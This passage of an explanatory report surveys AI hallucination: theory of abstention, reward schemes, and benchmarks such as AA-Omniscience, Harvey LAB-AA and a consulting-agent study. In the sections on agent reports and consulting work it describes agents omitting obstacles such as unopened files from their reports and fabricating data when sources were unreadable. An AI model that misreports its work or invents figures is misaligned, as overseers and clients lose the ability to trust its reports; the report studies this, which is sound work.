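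Some more recent proofs allow for abstention and examine how much a system can still answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that for a formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computer program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or disproves. This limit disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition. Imamura also notes that the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

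Another line of theory studies systems that are given examples of valid text and must produce new valid text. A system can avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe outputs. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that, if the system must cover a broad range, hallucination "can be minimized yet not completely eliminated". But *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the trade-off between breadth and hallucination depends on what the system has to learn. In some cases it needs a certain rate of hallucination to succeed at all, and in others no amount of hallucination makes its output broader.

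### Whether models can learn when to abstain

Abstaining works only if a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to OpenAI, argues that models cannot do this. On this view, the network has no internal state that corresponds to ignorance, and "I don't know" is just a phrase it has learned to produce in certain contexts.

The SimpleQA results are evidence against this. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered nearly all the others too, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. Assuming its other results stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the extra questions, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. But its refusals were far from reliable, because it was also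 wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer.

Some training makes models worse at declining to answer when they don't know. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a test of two pairs of models across 20 datasets, in which training for reasoning reduced the ability to abstain by 24% on average. He also cites an experiment in which training on maths problems made models more likely to call tools that did not exist. He suggests that rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model always to produce an answer. In his view, better tests are necessary but will not be enough.

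Several groups have tried giving models separate rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%, and proposes a method that adapts to the difficulty of each question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for abstaining shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

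The reward is hard to get right. If a model fails at most questions early in training, declining becomes its best option, and it may start to decline questions it could have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". A model that always declines also gets the same reward every time, which leaves further training with no signal to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse. *KARL* trained two small open models on 19,200 factual questions and reports that its method avoided the trap, while rival methods either lost a lot of accuracy or failed to reduce hallucination. These results are encouraging for short questions with one right answer, but a contract memo makes many claims, and the model would have to decide separately whether to make each one.

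### What abstention costs

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make models abstain. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. If not, it said "I don't know". Their published scores imply the following results for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Right | Wrong | Declined |
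|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| With the agreement check | 61% | 9% | 30% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors. It also threw away 10 right answers in every 100, and 13% of the answers that remained were still wrong. A stricter check would probably remove more errors, but it would leave more questions for people to answer.

If each error cost $2,000, an AI with Gemini's ordinary results would cost about $573 per task, including the tasks it passed to a person. Abstaining based on the agreement check would reduce this to about $268, still slightly more than the $260 a person would cost. SimpleQA is a deliberately hard memory test, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

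Even if a model abstained whenever it would otherwise hallucinate, the abstentions would limit automation. Suppose an agent receives 300 contract reviews, declines 100 and makes no false statements in the other 200. A lawyer still has to do a third of the reviews. If those are the hardest and take twice as long as the others, they account for half of the hours. The firm also has to keep lawyers who can do the hardest work, even though they no longer practise on the easier cases.

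Refusals accumulate over a long job just as errors do. If the agent declines each contract with a probability of one third, independently of the others, it will complete an eight-contract memo by itself only about 4% of the time. That rules out most automation, but the agent may still be a very good assistant. A lawyer would have to read fewer than three of the eight contracts on average, provided the agent's other findings were safe to accept.

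Customers may not welcome this caution. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to being told that the system did not know. A company that sells a chatbot to the public therefore has a reason to let it guess, while a law firm that is liable for the result has a reason to pay for a more cautious one.

False reports of work done should be much easier to eliminate, because the agent's log records what it did. The agent could report that it hadn't opened a contract, so the lawyer would know to read it, without withholding any of the work it had completed.

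## How often current models hallucinate

Many of the hallucination rates people quote for current models come from AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The test's headline rate is easy to misread.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to draw questions from authoritative sources and discard any that were too easy or ambiguous. Every question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. For that question, a grading model marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain, the grader records the question as not attempted.

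Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the shares of questions that a model gets right, gets partially right, gets wrong and declines, so that they add up to 1. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=c,\qquad \text{net score}=100(c-i),\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}=\frac{i}{1-c}.$$

The hallucination rate excludes every question the model got right. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has a rate of 50%, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

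The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for a share of all questions. Voss wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions, but in Artificial Analysis' own results, 22% is the share of one Grok 4.20 model's failures that were wrong answers. Voss also gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11%. The lower number is close to both the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong and the 4% rate of an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have mixed up the measures or the models.

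A model can have a low hallucination rate because it refuses to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues report that the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, came from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that declined every question would have had a net score of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models at launch.

### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, reducing them from 6,000 to 3,000 in version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some that had errors, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

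Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right on the new version and had a net score of 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on about $68-46=22$ questions in 100. It failed to give a correct answer on 32, so its hallucination rate was $22/32$, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 65% to 73%.

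Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a net score of 54. Its 11% rate is a share of the 42% of questions it did not get right, so it answered about 5 questions in 100 wrongly. The table adds two other models. Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. The last column shows the percentage of the answers each model gave that were wrong, excluding partial answers.

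| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

The last column is probably the most useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer. By that measure, an answer from Fable is about three times as likely to be wrong as one from Carbon, although Fable's hallucination rate is about six times as high.

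Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon has the highest net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If the penalty were less than about 0.6 points, Fable would beat Carbon because it answers more questions correctly. If it were more than about four points, Argon would be the best of the four, even though it leaves half of the questions unanswered. A firm that uses a model to suggest ideas and a firm that uses one to answer clients could reasonably choose different models.

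All these figures come from questions that Jackson and colleagues made hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, so they are a poor guide to how often a model is wrong on everyday questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. Because one wrong answer is enough to fail a question, a model can fail questions that it nearly always gets right.

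Newer models have been released since Fable 5.1 and Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. If both beat Fable 5.1's 68%, each answers no more than 32 questions in 100 incorrectly. The exact number is unclear because accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores slightly higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but its hallucination rate can't be inferred from that score either.

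### Changes since November 2025

When the test began, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of the total. By the time Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 and Fable 5.1 had 43.

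Much of this improvement came from models answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record score of Fable 5, released in June 2026, to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. On the original questions, Anthropic's best model, Fable 5.1, was right on 67% and wrong on about 24%, compared with 36% and 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its hallucination rate was higher, at about 73% compared with 48%, because it guessed at a larger share of the questions it did not get right. A company that tracked only this rate would conclude that the model had become worse, although it gave fewer wrong answers and many more right ones.

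Other models did become more willing to abstain. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, while its accuracy was almost the same. That means about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The number of wrong answers therefore roughly halved.

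The trend is not uniform. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Carbon's rate was nearly three times Argon's. In June 2026, rates ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was strongly correlated with model size but hallucination rate was not, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

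Small changes in the hallucination rate may mean nothing, because the published figures are sometimes inconsistent. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply a hallucination rate of about 62%, not the 50% that The Decoder reported. An earlier version of the firm's leaderboard put Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. The firm may have regraded or rerun some models. Such discrepancies are much too small to explain the rise in net scores from about 5 to more than 40.

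The change to version 1.1 makes the latest part of the trend harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis says most models score lower on the new questions because the easiest ones are gone. Yet Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46, and GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Carbon clearly leads on the new questions, but the difference between its score of 54 and Claude 4.1 Opus's 4.8 is not a reliable measure of a year's progress because the questions changed.

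Part of the gain may come from better recall instead of more knowledge. A study by Google Research and Technion found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts it tested but could not recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly (Dickson, 2026, *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*). The facts in the study were probably much better known than those in AA-Omniscience, on which GPT-5 was right only 39% of the time. Even so, the study suggests that models get some answers wrong because they stop searching their memory too early, and they could correct those without learning anything new.

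### When the model has documents

Grounded tests usually measure whether a model's output is supported by documents it was given. Vectara, which sells AI search tools to businesses, gives models documents to summarise. A detection model then judges whether each document supports its summary. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of all summaries that fail this check.

In July 2026, the rates were 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Voss. These second-hand numbers deserve some caution, given the trouble with Voss's figure for Carbon. Neither model is among the newest. Both rates are still far below most closed-book rates, as expected, since the model only has to stay close to a text it can see.

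The two kinds of rate can't be compared directly. A summary contains many claims and fails if even one is unsupported, so the rate per claim should be lower than 7%. A true claim can also fail if the model added it from memory. The test doesn't catch omissions, so a summary that leaves out the most important point passes easily. Omissions are a problem in grounded work. In a Yale study of first-year medical students who revised their clinical notes with AI drafts, the drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

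GDP.pdf, by the data company Surge AI, is a harder grounded test. Models complete 100 tasks using long professional documents, without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis runs each task five times and reports the all-pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest effort setting and 28.0% at its highest, and that Carbon scored 28.4%.

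The two thirds of Neon's answers that failed did not necessarily contain hallucinations, because an answer can also fail by omitting something, miscalculating or misunderstanding the request. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a model with a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. The judge also isn't given the source document, so it can overlook an invented detail that no criterion covers. The test shows that current models often fail to do everything a long document task requires, even when they are given the facts, but it doesn't measure how often they invent facts.

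Models that use search can also fail by citing sources that don't support their answers. Voss reports that in a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage, the three lowest-ranked AI platforms got citations wrong more often than answers. A reader who assumes that someone has checked a link would be worse off than one who saw no link.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Smyth et al. and Yang et al. found that agents often misreported their own work in the runs they studied, and the newest evidence suggests that this problem does not necessarily shrink as models improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests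 they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

If one of the eight Crestview contracts would not open and the memo discussed only the other seven, every sentence in the memo could be true, but the board might still buy the company without knowing about a clause in the eighth contract.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the same model's reports may be more honest in one product than in another. The AA-Omniscience benchmark would not detect these omissions, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on that benchmark.

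### Closed-book rates and performance at work

If a high closed-book hallucination rate made a model bad at professional work, the models with the lowest rates should do best on tests of that work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gives agents 91 tasks from four simulated projects, with thousands of source files. The agents have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. They receive Elo ratings, as in chess, so the larger the gap between two ratings, the more often the higher-rated agent should win.

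| Model | Closed-book hallucination rate | Closed-book accuracy | AA-Briefcase rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 1483 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 1609 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 1796 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68% | 1669 |

Argon hallucinates least and has the lowest work rating of the four. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should beat it about 86% of the time. Four models from two companies are too few to show that guessing makes an agent better at its job. Anthropic's models may rate higher because they are better at using files and producing documents. Accuracy follows the work ratings more closely than the hallucination rate does, perhaps because general ability raises both accuracy and work ratings.

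Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these differences, but the results are still mixed. From Argon to Carbon, the hallucination rate rose and the work rating rose by 126 points. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell by 41 points and the AA-Briefcase rating rose by about 90. But Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the GDPval office tasks. The firm noted that Astra took only 24 turns per task there, compared with Sol's 45, so its rating may have fallen because it did less work on each task.

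Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index cannot resolve this question, because the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience makes up 5% of the index. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's rise in the index to fewer hallucinations, but that link is partly a result of how the firm calculates the index.

So the closed-book rate poorly predicts rankings on these work tests. One likely reason is that the agents have tools. In AA-Briefcase the agent can open the source files, and in GDPval-AA it can also search the web. Suppose that looking things up gave a model the right answer to 90% of the questions it would otherwise fail, and that it behaved as before on the rest. Fable 5.1 would then be wrong on about 2 questions in 100 instead of 22, and Carbon on about 0.5 instead of 5. Fable would still make several times as many errors, but the gap would shrink from about 17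 questions in 100 to fewer than two. Differences in planning, calculation or presentation could easily outweigh a gap that small.

That calculation assumes that the model looks up whatever it doesn't know, which is doubtful for a model that tends to guess. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit work with tools because they are better at recognising when to use a search engine. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Jackson and colleagues' launch article, someone asks about "MCP", the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has no knowledge of it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and answer from the wrong pages. The closed-book rate may therefore matter more for open-ended research than for a contract review where the lawyer has already supplied the folder.

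The work tests may also miss hallucinations. In AA-Briefcase, the judges that apply the checklist see the finished document but not the files it cites, and Artificial Analysis tells them not to fail an item just because they cannot check a source. An agent could therefore cite a plausible file name for a precise but false figure and still pass. Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal test does compare the finished work with its sources.

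## How much failed professional work is due to hallucination

Failed work can contain a hallucination without having failed because of it. If the Crestview memo invents a right to terminate and also leaves out two contracts, deleting the invented right will not make the memo acceptable. The share of failed work that contains a hallucination is therefore an upper limit on the share that would have succeeded without one. The second share is the better guide to how much would change if models stopped hallucinating.

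Few tests of professional work allow an estimate of either figure. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal test, comes closest because it counts hallucinations separately from other faults. It has 120 unpublished tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Without internet access, an agent reads the case documents and writes memos, disclosure schedules, marked-up contracts and similar work. Each task has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, with a median of 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

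Three AI judges mark the work against these criteria. In a separate check, an AI model lists statements that contradict the case documents, cite something not in them, or make specific claims about the case with no basis. A second stage re-examines each item and dismisses the doubtful ones. A task's score is the share of judges who found the work met every criterion, but a single material hallucination reduces it to zero.

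### Two agents that fail for different reasons

The table shows some of the leading results in early December 2026. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much work a model puts into a task.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
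| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium) | 90.5% | 0.03 | 8.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at its highest setting, 85 points short of a perfect score. It averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task, or about seven in the whole test. Even if each occurred in a different task and was the only reason that task failed, hallucination would account for only about 6 of the lost points. Astra lost the other 79 or more because its work missed at least one criterion. Hallucination probably lowered the score by much less than 6 points. If the affected tasks would otherwise have passed as often as the rest, removing every hallucination would have raised the score from 15.0% to about 15.9%.

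Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum nearly doubled its score, from 8.1% to 15.0%. It did not hallucinate less often, so the gain came from meeting more of the criteria.

By contrast, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 covered the right points more often than any other model in the top 15, meeting 96.0% of the criteria, but it scored only 8.9%. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, 28 times as many as Astra.

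Artificial Analysis does not report what these models would have scored without the hallucination check. Another testing firm, Vals AI, ran Harvey's private tasks without one and published the results in *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. Vals AI warns that the two sets of results are not comparable, because it used different judges and gave the agents different tools, but they can still give a rough idea of how much the check lowers each model's score.

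| Model | Material hallucinations per task | Artificial Analysis, with check | Vals AI, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.06 | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.05 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen4 Max | 0.36 | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 0.62 | 13.1% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.74 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.75 | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 0.89 | 10.0% | 23.8% |

The two OpenAI models, which rarely hallucinated, scored about the same in both tests. Four of the five models that hallucinated more often scored roughly half as high with the check as without it. The fifth, Fable 5.2, scored higher with the check, which shows that the other differences between the tests can outweigh the effect of hallucination.

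Vals AI did not list Muse Spark 1.3, but four other Meta models passed 23% to 25% of its tasks. If Muse Spark would have passed 24% without a hallucination check, hallucination accounts for about 15 of the 91 points it lost, or roughly a sixth. The rest of its failures would have happened anyway. On the same assumption, though, nearly two thirds of its work that met every criterion contained a material hallucination.

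That last figure matters for the future of automation because an agent that met every criterion but hallucinated as often as Muse Spark would still fail most tasks, whereas one that hallucinated as rarely as Astra would pass at least 94%. Hallucination accounts for a small share of failures today partly because agents fail for so many other reasons. As agents get better at everything else, hallucination will become the main remaining problem for models that still do it.

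There are two reasons to treat Astra's low count with some caution. First, the check does not cover citations to cases, statutes or legal doctrine, so it would miss some of the most notorious legal hallucinations. An agent without internet access has to cite cases from memory, which is when it is most likely to invent them. Second, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol runs the check. All the OpenAI entries in the top 15 averaged fewer than 0.1 material hallucinations per task, while every other entry averaged at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less, but the checker might also miss the kinds of errors it would make itself. Artificial Analysis tested its three judges for bias towards their own model families and found little, but the hallucination check depends on a single model.

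If the check missed some hallucinations, Astra's true score should be lower than 15.0%. The judges would still have found a missed criterion in the work that accounts for the other 79 points. Hallucinations could have caused some of those misses, for instance if a memo reached the wrong conclusion because it relied on an invented case. Nobody has published how often that happened.

### Why meeting 94% of the criteria is not enough

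An agent that meets 93.8% of 55 criteria misses three or four of them on average. If its misses were independent, it would meet all 55 in only about 3% of tasks (0.938^55). Astra met all the criteria five times as often because its misses were concentrated in certain tasks. An agent with independent misses would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to complete nine tasks in ten.

Most work failed this test even before it included a hallucination check. When the first version launched in July 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria but completed only 14.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Thirteen of the 28 models completed no tasks.

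The same model can therefore look nearly ready or nearly useless depending on the marking rule. Harvey (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, the company's test of common legal tasks, and 2.5% on the version of LAB that requires work to meet every criterion. The tasks also differ, so the marking rule does not explain the whole gap.

Some failures under the strict rule have little to do with the quality of the legal work. Artificial Analysis treats a document with a slightly wrong filename as missing. Vals AI notes that Harvey also had to remove 17 criteria that no agent could meet. If each was in a different task, even a perfect agent could have passed only 86% of the tasks in the earlier version.

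The remaining misses may come more from trouble managing long tasks than from gaps in legal knowledge. Harvey trained a model on long legal tasks, and it improved on other tests of legal agents, including ones it had not seen in training, but its scores on tests of legal knowledge stayed about the same. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, this training should have helped much less.

### Wrong readings of real documents

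The legal scores show that an agent missed something but not why. AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test, gives more detail. It has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents on subjects such as health spending, trade and energy costs. Agents can write and run code, and they answer each question with a single number or name, which is either right or wrong.

Each agent attempts every question five times, and the main score, pass^5, is the share of questions it gets right all five times. Claude Opus 5 had the best score at launch, 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 62.5%, which is 50 questions compared with 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. The best average on a single attempt is 71.3%, and one model has solved 91.3% of the questions at least once.

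At launch, Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the agent settled on a wrong interpretation or source early and kept to it for the rest of the attempt. Suppose an agent has to work out how much California spent on Medicaid, the public health programme, and decides at the start that the question concerns only the federal share. It may then find the column for that share and add it up correctly, with no later step looking suspicious, and still submit the wrong total.

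In one sense every failure on this test is a hallucination, because the agent presents a wrong total as fact. But counting them all as hallucinations would hide that they need different fixes. An agent that invents a figure needs to stick to its sources, while one that adds up the wrong column needs to reconsider what the question means.

Another kind of failure, overriding the evidence in favour of a general assumption, is closer to invention. It occurred in 43% of failed attempts for the median model and 54% for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 usually interpreted specialist terms correctly, misreading them in 23% of its failures, compared with 48% for Kimi K3. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied more on its sources, but made errors in modelling, scaling or adding up in 51% of its failures and skipped checks in 39%.

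These percentages add up to more than 100 because an attempt can fail in several ways at once. For example, an agent that adopts a wrong interpretation at the start may later ignore a footnote that contradicts it, and the attempt then counts under both headings. Keeping to the evidence might therefore have prevented fewer than 43% of the failures. Even so, unsupported assumptions seem to play a much larger part here than material hallucinations do in Astra's legal work.

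Repeated attempts also reveal failures that do not come from a lack of ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81% of the questions right at least once but only 41% right every time, so for 40% of the questions it could find the right answer but did not do so reliably. Artificial Analysis argues that such answers still need checking, which is the work the agent was supposed to remove.

Finance agents have similar difficulties. In an older test by Vals AI, the best models scored above 70% in categories that mostly require finding and summarising information, such as earnings analysis. The best score was 52% for comparing companies, which involves reconciling several documents, and about 35% for financial modelling. If the agents failed mainly because they invented facts, they would probably have scored lower on finding and summarising information.

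### How failures change as models improve

AA-Briefcase, whose Elo ratings were discussed earlier, is closer to the messiness of ordinary office work. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey built its four projects, each spanning several simulated weeks. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of them contradict each other. For a single task, an agent may have to search hundreds of files for requirements missing from the instructions.

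Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that weaker models most often failed to carry out the task at all. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable documents, or submitted nothing. When stronger models failed, they usually produced a usable document but missed some requirements, including ones hidden in the files. Incorrect or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common at every level.

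The firm reports each type of failure as a share of all failures at that level. Stronger models had fewer basic failures, so oversights made up a larger share of their failures, but they did not necessarily overlook more requirements than weaker models. Hallucination could likewise come to cause a larger share of failures even while models hallucinate less.

Having more files to read made the work harder, but it was not the main source of failure. The strongest group of models passed about 40% of the checks that required five or more source files and about 55% of those that required only the instructions. Misreporting a source is unlikely to explain most of the roughly 45% of instructions-only checks that they failed, since those checks did not require opening any files.

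Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate when the test launched in June 2026, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, newer models have much higher Elo ratings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads with 1811. These ratings do not show how many tasks the newer models complete in full.

AA-Briefcase also does not show how many failures involved hallucination, because its judges do not see the files that the work cites. Some hallucinations will be counted as incorrect analysis, and others will not be counted as failures at all.

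### Invented data and unread files

Fabrication was much more prominent when human experts marked the work. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, gave 70 management consulting tasks to three research agents, which search for information and write reports. Former consultants from leading firms scored each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including the accuracy of facts and sources. Each task also had about 15 specific checks that a response had to pass.

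A response was acceptable if it passed at least 80% of the checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and did not score zero on any of them. Only 29 of the 210 responses were acceptable. A language model then sorted the experts' written comments into types of fault. The table shows how many of each agent's 70 responses had each fault.

| Fault | o3 deep research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 210 responses |
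|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors that spread | 37 | 38 | 21 | 96 |
| Fabricated data | 17 | 48 | 16 | 81 |
| Missing section | 16 | 25 | 16 | 57 |
| Planted trap not noticed | 10 | 24 | 13 | 47 |
| Files not read | 3 | 27 | 4 | 34 |
| Hallucinated citation | 11 | 7 | 5 | 23 |

Fabricated data appeared in 39% of the responses and calculation errors in 46%. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for more than half of the fabrications. In a task about delivery riders in India, it cited a datasheet for a Chinese electronic component and two programming questions from Stack Overflow. All the pages existed, so a reader who only checked that the links worked would have found nothing wrong.

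Claude also failed to read its files in 27 responses, far more than the other two agents. Asthana and colleagues describe it as generating content aggressively when it cannot access its sources. The study does not report how many of those 27 responses contained fabricated data, but if all of them did, failures to open files might have led to more than half of Claude's 48 fabrications. If the failures did cause the fabrications, better file handling would have prevented many of them without making the model any more likely to report missing information.

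The tasks contained deliberate traps, some of which an agent could fall into without inventing anything. In one task, a telecoms company wanted to compare its call centre with the best in the industry. Its calls took an average of 6.8 minutes, and a slide gave the benchmark as 5.5. A footnote in a policy document corrected this to 6.2, because the lower figure left out complex calls and time spent on training. An agent that used the slide would report a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6. Both 6.8 and 5.5 appeared in the folder's documents, so a check for fabricated data would not catch the error.

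To see which faults were decisive, the researchers looked at 12 near misses, which passed at least 80% of the specific checks and scored 2 or more on every criterion but one. The failing criterion was the accuracy of calculations and other operations in five cases, the accuracy of facts and sources in four, and format in three. The four cases that fell short only on facts and sources make up a third of the near misses, a much larger share than in Astra's legal work, though 12 cases are too few for a reliable percentage. Most rejected responses were far from acceptable, as 151 of the 181 had already failed the specific checks, often with several faults at once.

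It is also hard to say exactly how many responses contained fabrications. The experts gave 45 responses a zero for data accuracy, the lowest score, while the language model found signs of fabrication in the comments on 81. When the researchers sorted the comments again with a simple keyword program, its results overlapped with the model's by only about a third on average. The paper also reports 50 calculation errors in its text but 96 in its table. Experts who gave a response a low score for facts usually gave it a low score for calculations too, with a correlation of 0.74. A calculation based on an invented figure is wrong on both counts, so even a careful grader cannot always separate the two kinds of error.

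The agents in this study are also several generations old. OpenAI's o3 dates from 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 is well behind the current Claude models. The results are good evidence that fabrication can be a major cause of failed professional work, but weak evidence that it still is for the best models.

### The missing human score

None of these tests shows how often a competent professional would pass, so Astra's score of 15% on Harvey LAB-AA shows that it rarely meets every criterion, but not that it does worse than a lawyer. A lawyer who had a 97% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about 19% of the time. Real lawyers may do much better than that, or they may disagree with the criteria.

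An earlier study, the Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025, compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven kinds of task. The tools often matched or beat the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). The tasks, such as extracting information from documents and answering questions about them, were narrower than most of Harvey's. The study shows that a human comparison is feasible, but not how lawyers would score on long assignments.

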